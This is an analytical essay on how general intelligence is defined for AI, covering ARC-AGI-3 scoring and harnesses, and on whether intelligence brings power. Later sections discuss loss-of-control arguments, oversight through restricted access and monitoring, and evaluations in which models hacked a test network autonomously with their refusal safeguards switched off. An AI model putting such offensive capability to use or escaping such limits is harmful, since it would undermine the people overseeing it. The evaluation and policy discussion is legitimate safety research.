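| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

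The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as a Competent AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Probably no human could do that, since few people are better at accounting than half of all accountants, let alone also better at translation and programming than half of all translators and programmers. Chen and his co-authors require only the abilities of an individual human. This difference explains part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived, because two people could agree on everything a model can do but apply different standards.

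The paralysed physicist is not a counterexample to the grid, because Morris and her co-authors ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. In their view, physical tasks add to a system's generality but aren't required for AGI. They also ignore how a system gets its results, so Block's table of answers could reach the highest level. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, used a table of this kind as an objection to Chen and his co-authors.

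A greater practical difficulty is that the grid has no test. Morris and her co-authors didn't choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts their criticism that the DeepMind grid makes generality all or nothing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or their tests, which leaves the decision largely to a company that builds the systems.

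In March 2026, DeepMind researchers proposed a way to test AI systems for general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The researchers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people each system beat in each faculty. The tasks would be kept private so that no company could train a model on the answers, and an outside body would check the results.

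This brings the task-based account close to the psychometric one, especially to the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues have to show that a memory task measures memory, while an employer who uses a typing test doesn't need to provide similar evidence.

The profile also gives an odd result for paralysed people. Burnell and colleagues put motor control and speech under a faculty they call generation, which covers carrying out actions rather than deciding on them. They also say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Taken literally, this means that a physicist with locked-in syndrome who outscored everyone at reasoning would lack that generality, because he would do badly on generation. The profile itself would describe him well, showing one very low score next to some very high ones, but it would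 be a mistake to turn it into a verdict on his intelligence.

### Which tasks are cognitive

Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias when critics reply that humans can also control their bodies. Daniel Story's comment on Daily Nous raises the problem that a definition based on human abilities is already anthropocentric, so Chen and his co-authors need another reason to leave movement out. This is a harder problem for them than whether the word "almost" leaves room for exceptions.

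Morris and her co-authors define cognitive tasks as non-physical ones. That definition is clear, but it doesn't explain why physical tasks should be excluded. The example of Hawking suggests a reason, since nobody thinks less of a person's intelligence because he can't move. But the same is true of people who are blind or deaf, so this reason would also exclude seeing and hearing, which both Hendrycks's and DeepMind's lists include.

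In *Intelligence Socialism*, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese questions whether we should leave out physical skills. She calls the view that theoretical or intellectual skills have a special connection with intelligence "elitism". She defends the opposite view, "socialism", on which mathematics and chess don't differ in intelligence from carpentry and football just because they are less physical. She counts only areas of learned expertise as skills, which excludes abilities like moving a thumb.

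She calls a skill theoretical if it aims at truth or knowledge, and embodied if using it requires muscles that we can control. Under these definitions, skills don't divide neatly into thinking and doing. Chess is neither theoretical nor embodied, because its aim is to win and people can play it in their heads. Making an assertion is both, because it aims at truth and requires a tongue or a hand.

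Pavese argues that if we judge intelligence by behaviour, all skilful behaviour is intelligent simply because it is skilful. She then extends this to the mental processes behind the behaviour, on the principle that similar effects have similar causes. The first step is plausible, since a midfielder who anticipates where a defender will be in two seconds is predicting and planning, even if she couldn't explain how. The second step is weaker, because Block's machine gives the same replies as a person by a completely different process.

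Some AI researchers go further than Pavese and rate physical skills above intellectual ones, because it is harder to program a robot to hold an egg without breaking it than to program a computer to play chess. Pavese sets this argument aside. The argument isn't strong, because it is also hard to build a machine that digests grass, which cows do without needing intelligence.

Accepting Pavese's view would not support the control definition. A dancer practising alone changes almost nothing around her, but her dancing is as skilful as it would be on stage. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands can no longer operate, but she may still have much of her skill and be able to tell a trainee where to cut.

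### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, objects to measuring intelligence by success at tasks of any kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that success at a task shows skill, and that a developer can give a system skill with enough training data. Suppose two students get the same mark in an algebra exam, one after ten lessons and the other after memorising the answers to 50,000 similar questions. The mark shows that they are equally skilled at questions of that kind, but not how they would do in a subject that neither has studied.

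Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. By this standard, the first student is more intelligent, and Block's table scores very low.

Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. They do play equally well, but most people would say the faster learner had shown more talent. The reply works better against someone who denies that slow learners have *any* general intelligence. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought the chess example understated the difference, because a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs.

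The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because learning is itself a cognitive task. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes picking up an unfamiliar game in ten minutes, a system that needs a million practice games fails at one of the tasks. DeepMind's grid requires the ability to learn new skills for the same reason. The two sides still differ on how much this ability should count compared with what a system already knows.

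Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, show how hard it is to stop developers from raising a model's score by training it on similar tasks. Each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, and the official ones are private. But a model can generate thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check its solutions and train on the ones that worked. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, thinks something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours.

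### Games without instructions

ARC Prize responded by replacing the puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide.

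The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a machine completes,

level score = (h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the number taken by roughly the middle performer among the people who finished that level. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the person earns a small bonus, but no game can score more than 100% overall.

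Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If a machine finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline, it scores 25% on each, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 × 25% = 10%. If it matches the human baseline on those three levels and then gets stuck, it scores 40%.

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person would not have finished them all. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the easier games that ARC Prize has made public. The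 gap between people and the models was still very large, but it was smaller than the gap between 100% and less than 1%.

Counting actions fits Chollet's definition only in part. It measures how much experience of a game the machine needed, but not how much training it had before it saw the game. ARC Prize deals with this by designing games in which specialised knowledge shouldn't help, instead of subtracting that knowledge from the score. The count also excludes thinking, however long it takes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 to test on 55 private games in September, or around $475 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried.

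### The same model with a better memory

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize at first reported official scores only for a deliberately simple harness, because it didn't want to measure the ingenuity of people who built better ones. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without help, and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using other games. On another game, it scored 0% both times.

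In July, OpenAI made a more general complaint, that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, as its own products do, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize responded that it avoids settings specific to one company so that its comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

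ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. At its highest effort on the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

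In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the games, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The gap between the two setups looks like a machine version of the paraplegic genius case, since the model is the same in both and only its connection to the game differs. Judging GPT-6 Astra by its score of 17.5% would be the same kind of mistake as concluding that a locked-in patient can't think because she doesn't answer.

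But the comparison with paralysis is only partly right. The model can press the same keys and click on the same cells in either setup, so it hasn't lost any means of action. The standard setup takes away its memory of its own reasoning, which is more like amnesia. A chess player who forgot after every move why she made it, and had only a few notes to rely on, would think worse as well as play worse, whereas the paralysed physicist thinks as well as before. The low score therefore accurately measures how well the model plays under those conditions, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do when it keeps its reasoning.

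Whether that memory belongs to the model depends on where an agent ends. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers increasingly sell models and tools together. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. To keep the comparison fair, they would give human test-takers the same tools.

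By that rule, the adapted setup is fairer than the standard one for comparing machines with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra with a harness that let it write and run its own programs. The human testers had no such tool, and ARC Prize rightly describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The standard setup is still useful for testing what a model can do with very little support, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that little support.

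ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, even though it surpassed the human baseline. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people have to learn. Under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI would have to acquire *any* skill a human can, but the games test only one kind of learning.

### Too uneven for one scale

If success at one kind of task isn't enough, researchers have to combine results from many kinds. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any way of doing this is arbitrary. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, but they think the possible goals and environments are too varied to fit on a single scale.

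Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 in mathematics and 20 in understanding people's feelings, while a woman scores 60 in both. If the two abilities count equally, she is ahead by 60 to 57.5. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, the machine is ahead by 65 to 60. We cannot learn which weights to use by studying the machine or the woman.

Human performance isn't a neutral standard either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people are bad at arithmetic, can hold very little in working memory, and would fail at almost everything on the sea floor. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they can't spell. Calling a language model unintelligent because it stops working in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as calling humans unintelligent because they do worse than dolphins in the sea.

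This is a good argument against a single number, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one system does at least as well as another on every task that anyone cares about, and better on some, it ranks higher whatever the weights. For example, GPT-6.2 beats GPT-5.6 on all three ARC tests. Comparisons between machines and people are harder, because each usually does better at some tasks.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest measuring how uneven a model's scores are across tasks. They express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, limit extreme values, and then calculate how far the scores spread around their mean. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above a group of human experts on mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual reasoning,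 which gives an average of 0.49 and an unevenness of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its average rose to 1.38 and its unevenness fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few for a real assessment, and the researchers offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

They would still give each system a level on DeepMind's grid, but based on its weakest ability rather than the average of its abilities. This method doesn't require weighting the tasks, which answers part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection. But it depends even more on which tasks are on the list, since adding a single task that a system can't do gives it the lowest level. The paralysed physicist would get the lowest level if the list included lifting a cup.

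## Whether intelligence brings power, and what follows for arguments about AI

The claim that a superintelligent machine would have great control over the world is true by definition if intelligence means control, and the open question is whether anyone can build such a machine. If intelligence means cognitive ability, the claim is a prediction about what would happen once someone built one, and it could be false.

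Many arguments about AI rely on some version of the claim that intelligence brings power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, found six arguments from four speakers that go roughly as follows. The first step is that AI will soon surpass human intelligence. The second, which links intelligence to power, is that a much more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. The conclusion is that people couldn't control such an AI or bargain with it, which would leave them open to manipulation and abuse.

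*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, bases the step from intelligence to power on the historical claim that "intelligence is what bestowed us dominion over the planet". The same passage warns that machines may soon have both greater intelligence than ours and the ability to manipulate their environment. If intelligence were defined as that ability, the warning would list the same thing twice. The paper evidently means something else by intelligence, so its claim about dominion is not true by definition and needs evidence.

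### Two meanings in one argument

Here is a short version of the argument:

1. AI companies will build machines more intelligent than any person.
2. A more intelligent being has more control over the world than a less intelligent one.
3. Therefore, AI companies will build machines with more control over the world than any person.

People who defend the first premise usually point to what models can do on tests, such as proving theorems or beating the human baseline at unfamiliar games, which is evidence of cognitive ability. If they then defend the second premise by defining intelligence as the ability to get what one wants, they have changed the meaning of the word. Using that definition in both premises makes the second trivial, but then proving a theorem no longer shows that the first is true. If intelligence means cognitive ability in both, proving a theorem supports the first premise,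 but the second needs evidence of its own.

Critics of AI-risk arguments have complained about this for years. When some writers suggested replacing "intelligence" with "optimizer", meaning a process that changes its environment to reach a set result, one opponent answered that the new word assumed the conclusion. If only dangerous machines fit the definition, calling a machine an optimizer already assumes that it is dangerous. His example was a program that designs aircraft wings by testing a huge number of shapes in a simulator. It searches very well, but it only improves a number inside the simulator, and its skill gives it no goal involving real wings and no way to build one.

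He also imagined two machines with the same aims, including disturbing the world as little as possible. The more intelligent machine would find a way to do its job with less disturbance, so measuring intelligence by the size of the change would rank it lower. This is a good objection to that measure, but not to measuring how well a machine achieves its aims.

Neither example shows that AI is safe. Someone who is worried about AI can argue, without using the word "intelligence", that companies are building machines that plan, do research and find security flaws better than people do, and that such machines will be able to get their way even when people oppose them. Whether that argument is right does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

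The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, restate the worry in much the same way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they propose to stop using the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence". They think the important concept is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", which is almost exactly what the control definition means by intelligence. The worry is then that increasing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that more power leads to a loss of human control.

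Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. They say that people who fear superintelligence have little hope of preventing more capable systems from gaining more power, and therefore try to ensure that very powerful systems have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent that gain in power by limiting what AI systems have access to and by monitoring and auditing them. This disagreement is about facts and policy, and readers can follow it without deciding what intelligence is.

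Dropping the word also reveals a risk that the short argument leaves out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. If a company lets a crude program decide which invoices to pay, and nobody checks the payments, the program has power over the company's money. Showing that a machine isn't very intelligent therefore doesn't show that it has little power.

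### Test scores and what people achieve

The easiest place to look for a link between cognitive ability and power is among people, because psychologists can test them when they are young and see what becomes of them. The Estonian sociologist Tarmo Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, brings together meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. These are some of the correlations with test scores:

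| Outcome | Correlation | Expected position of someone with an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | Above 87% of people |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 | Above 81% |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 | Above 71% |
| Income | 0.20 | Above 66% |
| Success in negotiations | 0.07 | Above 56% |

The last column follows from the correlations if every variable has a bell-shaped distribution. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so the expected income is 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is more than about 66% of people earn.

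Test scores clearly correlate with success, but the correlation is weaker for income than for education, and very weak for negotiation, the skill a machine would need if it had to persuade people. The negotiation figure comes from only five studies. Parents' income predicts a person's income as well as the person's own test score does; both correlations are 0.20.

Strenze describes three explanations for these correlations. Ability may help people solve the problems they face in getting a good job. A comfortable home may raise both test scores and earnings. Or colleges and employers may pick people because of their scores, whatever the scores measure. The second explanation can't fully explain the correlations, since scores still predict success after researchers allow for the parents' education, jobs and income. *More than general intelligence* cites studies that compare members of the same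 family, who usually share a home and parents, and concludes that general intelligence probably affects social status.

The third explanation also applies to AI. Companies give more work and wider permissions to models that do well on tests, so a model can gain power because people reward its ability, without having to outwit anyone.

Estimates of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance have fallen. According to *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), an influential 1998 analysis put it at 0.51, a 2022 revision by Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31, and data from this century give 0.22.

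Much of the dispute is about how to correct the raw figures. Suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.20 between workers' test scores and their bosses' ratings. Bosses rate inconsistently, which lowers the correlation. If two bosses' ratings of the same workers correlate at only 0.6, the usual correction divides 0.20 by the square root of 0.6 and gets 0.26. If the firm hired only high scorers, its workers' scores also vary less than its applicants' did, which lowers the correlation further. If the applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out, a second correction raises 0.26 to 0.37.

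The second correction is the disputed one. Earlier researchers knew the spread of applicants' scores in only some of the studies but applied the same correction to all of them, including studies of workers who had not been hired for their test scores. Sackett and his colleagues thought this inflated the estimate. Their critics answer that leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low, and that the revision should have allowed for how complex each job was. But even if the correlation were 0.51, other causes would account for about three-quarters of the differences in performance.

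People who doubt that intelligence brings power sometimes point to individuals with record IQs and modest careers. This sample is biased, because people with greater achievements are usually known for those instead of their IQs. Lists of people with the highest IQs also tend to include Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tests are also poor at telling the very highest scorers apart. Only about one person in 30,000 should have an IQ of 160 or higher, so a publisher who tries out a test on a few thousand people will probably not find anyone at that level.

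Long-term studies of gifted children are more informative. American psychologists have followed people who scored in the top 1% in mathematics before they were 13, and those near the top of that group went on to earn more doctorates and patents than those near the bottom. Extra ability therefore seems to keep helping with technical work, but the cleverest person won't necessarily be the most powerful. If the correlation of 0.20 between IQ and income holds at the extremes, someone with an IQ of 160 should expect to earn more than about 79% of people. That is a comfortable income, but it wouldn't give her much influence over how the world is run.

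These figures come from comparing people with each other, so they are a poor guide to what a machine far more capable than any person could do. Height may hardly predict which professional basketball players score most, but a team of young children would lose every game. Income and promotion also depend on doing better than other people, so if everyone became cleverer, the number of chief executives would stay the same. The evidence from people supports the modest claim that ability usually helps and many other things matter too.

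### Whether power comes from tools

People today can alter the climate and fly to the moon, though their brains are about the same as those of people 50,000 years ago. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that our power comes from knowledge, tools and technology rather than biology. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors.

A related argument is that tools accumulate slowly, which limits what intelligence can achieve. Bronze Age smiths were intelligent enough to make steel, but they lacked hot enough furnaces, good ways to judge the mixture of iron and carbon, and trade routes that could supply a large workshop. Each improvement in tools made the next one possible. If Max Planck, a founder of quantum physics, had been born into a band of Stone Age hunters, he might have become an excellent hunter, but he couldn't have discovered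 quantum mechanics. On this view, a brilliant machine would face the same delays as a brilliant person, because it would have to wait for factories, experiments and money.

How much waiting matters depends on its share of a project's time. Suppose thinking takes up 40% of the time, and building equipment and running experiments take up the other 60%. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would finish the project only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. If thinking took up 90% of the time, the same machine would finish almost ten times as fast. The machine might also need fewer experiments, since a good researcher can often see that a test isn't worth running.

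A more provocative version of the same argument is that the world already has billions of general intelligences, many of them unemployed or working for a few dollars a day, yet nobody proposes to solve scientific problems by raising the birth rate. If we were short of minds, employers would be competing for them. One answer is that a child takes twenty years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of its best model at once. The copies might also be faster, cheaper and better at working together than people, which would make them enormously useful even if none was cleverer than a human expert.

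The case from history is also weaker for machines than for Planck, because an AI system starts with most of what people have published and the factories and networks they have already built. It could skip much of the accumulation of knowledge and tools that has taken people since the Stone Age. Making those tools also took intelligence. Chimpanzees have lived among the same rocks for as long as we have, and none has smelted iron. Human history suggests that intelligence isn't enough for power, since people spent most of it without metal, but also that beings without our kind of intelligence don't get the tools at all.

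In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski recounts how Australia sent soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns in the 1930s to massacre the emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. Even a large group with better technology can therefore fail against much less intelligent creatures.

He is joking about the guerrilla tactics. In 1932 the army sent only a few men with two machine guns, who killed some of the birds, wasted a lot of ammunition and withdrew. The government later paid bounties to hunters, who killed tens of thousands. The episode shows that being cleverer doesn't guarantee that a particular plan will succeed, especially a cheap and hasty one. But the emus had no control over whether Australians turned their land into wheat fields, and that probably affected them more than the machine guns did.

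### Proxies, and what developers select for

Another reason for doubt is that every test of intelligence is only a proxy for the ability to change the world, and a proxy often stops working once people aim at it directly. Breeding people for high IQ scores might produce a population that was very good at puzzles but couldn't hold a conversation. Similarly, a company could train a model to get an extraordinary score and find that the model was not much use.

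This warning about scores is fair, but proxies can still matter a great deal. Speed is only a proxy for how long it takes to cross the Atlantic, because passengers also spend time boarding and waiting. Suppose a ship takes 100 hours, a plane takes 6, and either journey involves another 4 hours at the terminals. The plane is about 17 times as fast, and the whole journey by plane still takes about a tenth as long, at 10 hours instead of 104.

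Developers also don't have to rely on the proxy. They want models that get things done, so they keep and copy those that do and abandon those that only do well on tests. I find this the most persuasive reply, but customers pay for a model that does their accounts, not for one that could take over the firm. Selection therefore favours models that give customers power, and favours the ability to take power from them only to the extent that it depends on the same skills, as it probably does with persistence and planning.

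### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. If a machine becomes a better adviser, the people it advises become more capable too. They accept that chess is an exception, because a player with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events like elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

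The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they weren't talking about biological limits. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and AI may improve them further. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from vast amounts of calculation, so a well-equipped team can extract nearly all the useful information from the data. A tie between machines and such teams would fit this prediction, while a large and lasting lead for the machines would count against it.

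*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion, points out that when machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, but it isn't obvious what they would move to when machines replace brains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to specify what AI systems should do and to supervise them. But supervision is also mental work, and a supervisor who can't follow what a machine is doing may approve whatever it proposes.

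In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a machine can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. A more intelligent program couldn't change that without the agreement of the people in charge. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, so they are partly recommending these limits. If companies compete by giving their models more access, the limits will weaken.

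*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that they infer too much from the pace of change. AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies or that its later effects will be gradual too. This seems right, although slow adoption would still give people more time to respond.

### A machine on a server

Cegłowski compared an AI on a server to Hawking with his cat, since both would have to rely on persuasion. The comparison was reasonable in 2016, but by 2026 developers routinely connected models to tools that let them run programs and send commands over networks, so a model could do a great deal without having a body or persuading anyone.

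The clearest evidence comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an imitation company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a much smaller and weakly defended network. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute admitted it was surprised by the speed of progress. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

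This is a better test of the link between ability and control than comparing people's incomes. All the models worked on the same network, and none had money, fame or a body. The newer models got control and the older one didn't, mostly because of differences between the models themselves. Those differences might be in hacking skill rather than general ability, since developers can train a model specifically on security problems.

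The institute reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that for the test it switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. No security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. People also gave the models their initial connection to the network and permission to attack it.

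A second set of tests used real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. More ability again brought more control, but neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

AI systems also act on the physical world through people who want their help. The guide mentions that OpenAI's engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalized advice about pesticides. Hawking also acted mostly through other people, but he could hold only a few conversations a day, while a model that advises thousands of farmers can change what they spray on many fields.

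It is less clear whether models can get people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one well-known set of experiments, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose no more than a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. Many people give that much to charity without being persuaded by a model, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether a model could talk an engineer into handing over a password.

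Cegłowski was right that a machine with no connection to anything would be powerless, however clever it was. But his comparison exaggerates the importance of having a body. Although a model with network access can't put a cat into a carrier, it may be able to break into computers.

### Evidence that would settle more of this

The hacking tests varied the model and kept the network the same. A more useful experiment would vary the model's access as well. Here are invented success rates for such an experiment:

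| | Little access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0% | 40% |
| Stronger model | 5% | 95% |

These results would suggest that ability matters a great deal once a model has wide access but hardly at all before then, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to restrict access. If the stronger model instead succeeded 90% of the time with little access, it would be gaining power on its own, and restrictions would be much less reassuring. The institute could begin by repeating its test without the setup error and with a security team on duty.

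Success against alert defenders who had AI of their own would raise confidence further, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect those defenders to roughly keep up. So would a model that was better at many unrelated things, such as negotiating contracts and running a business, without special training for each, since that would suggest that its performance came from general ability. Confidence would also rise if models needed far fewer experiments than human scientists to make the same discoveries, because the argument from slow tool-building assumes that they would have to wait about as long as we do.

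Confidence that intelligence brings power should fall if models' scores on reasoning tests kept rising while their real-world results stayed flat, even with good tools and wide permissions. It should also fall if people with last year's model could regularly match this year's model working alone, or if ordinary precautions such as limited permissions and human monitoring continued to work against each new generation. We would learn very little from the failure of a model without tools or permissions, because even an extremely capable machine would fail under those conditions.
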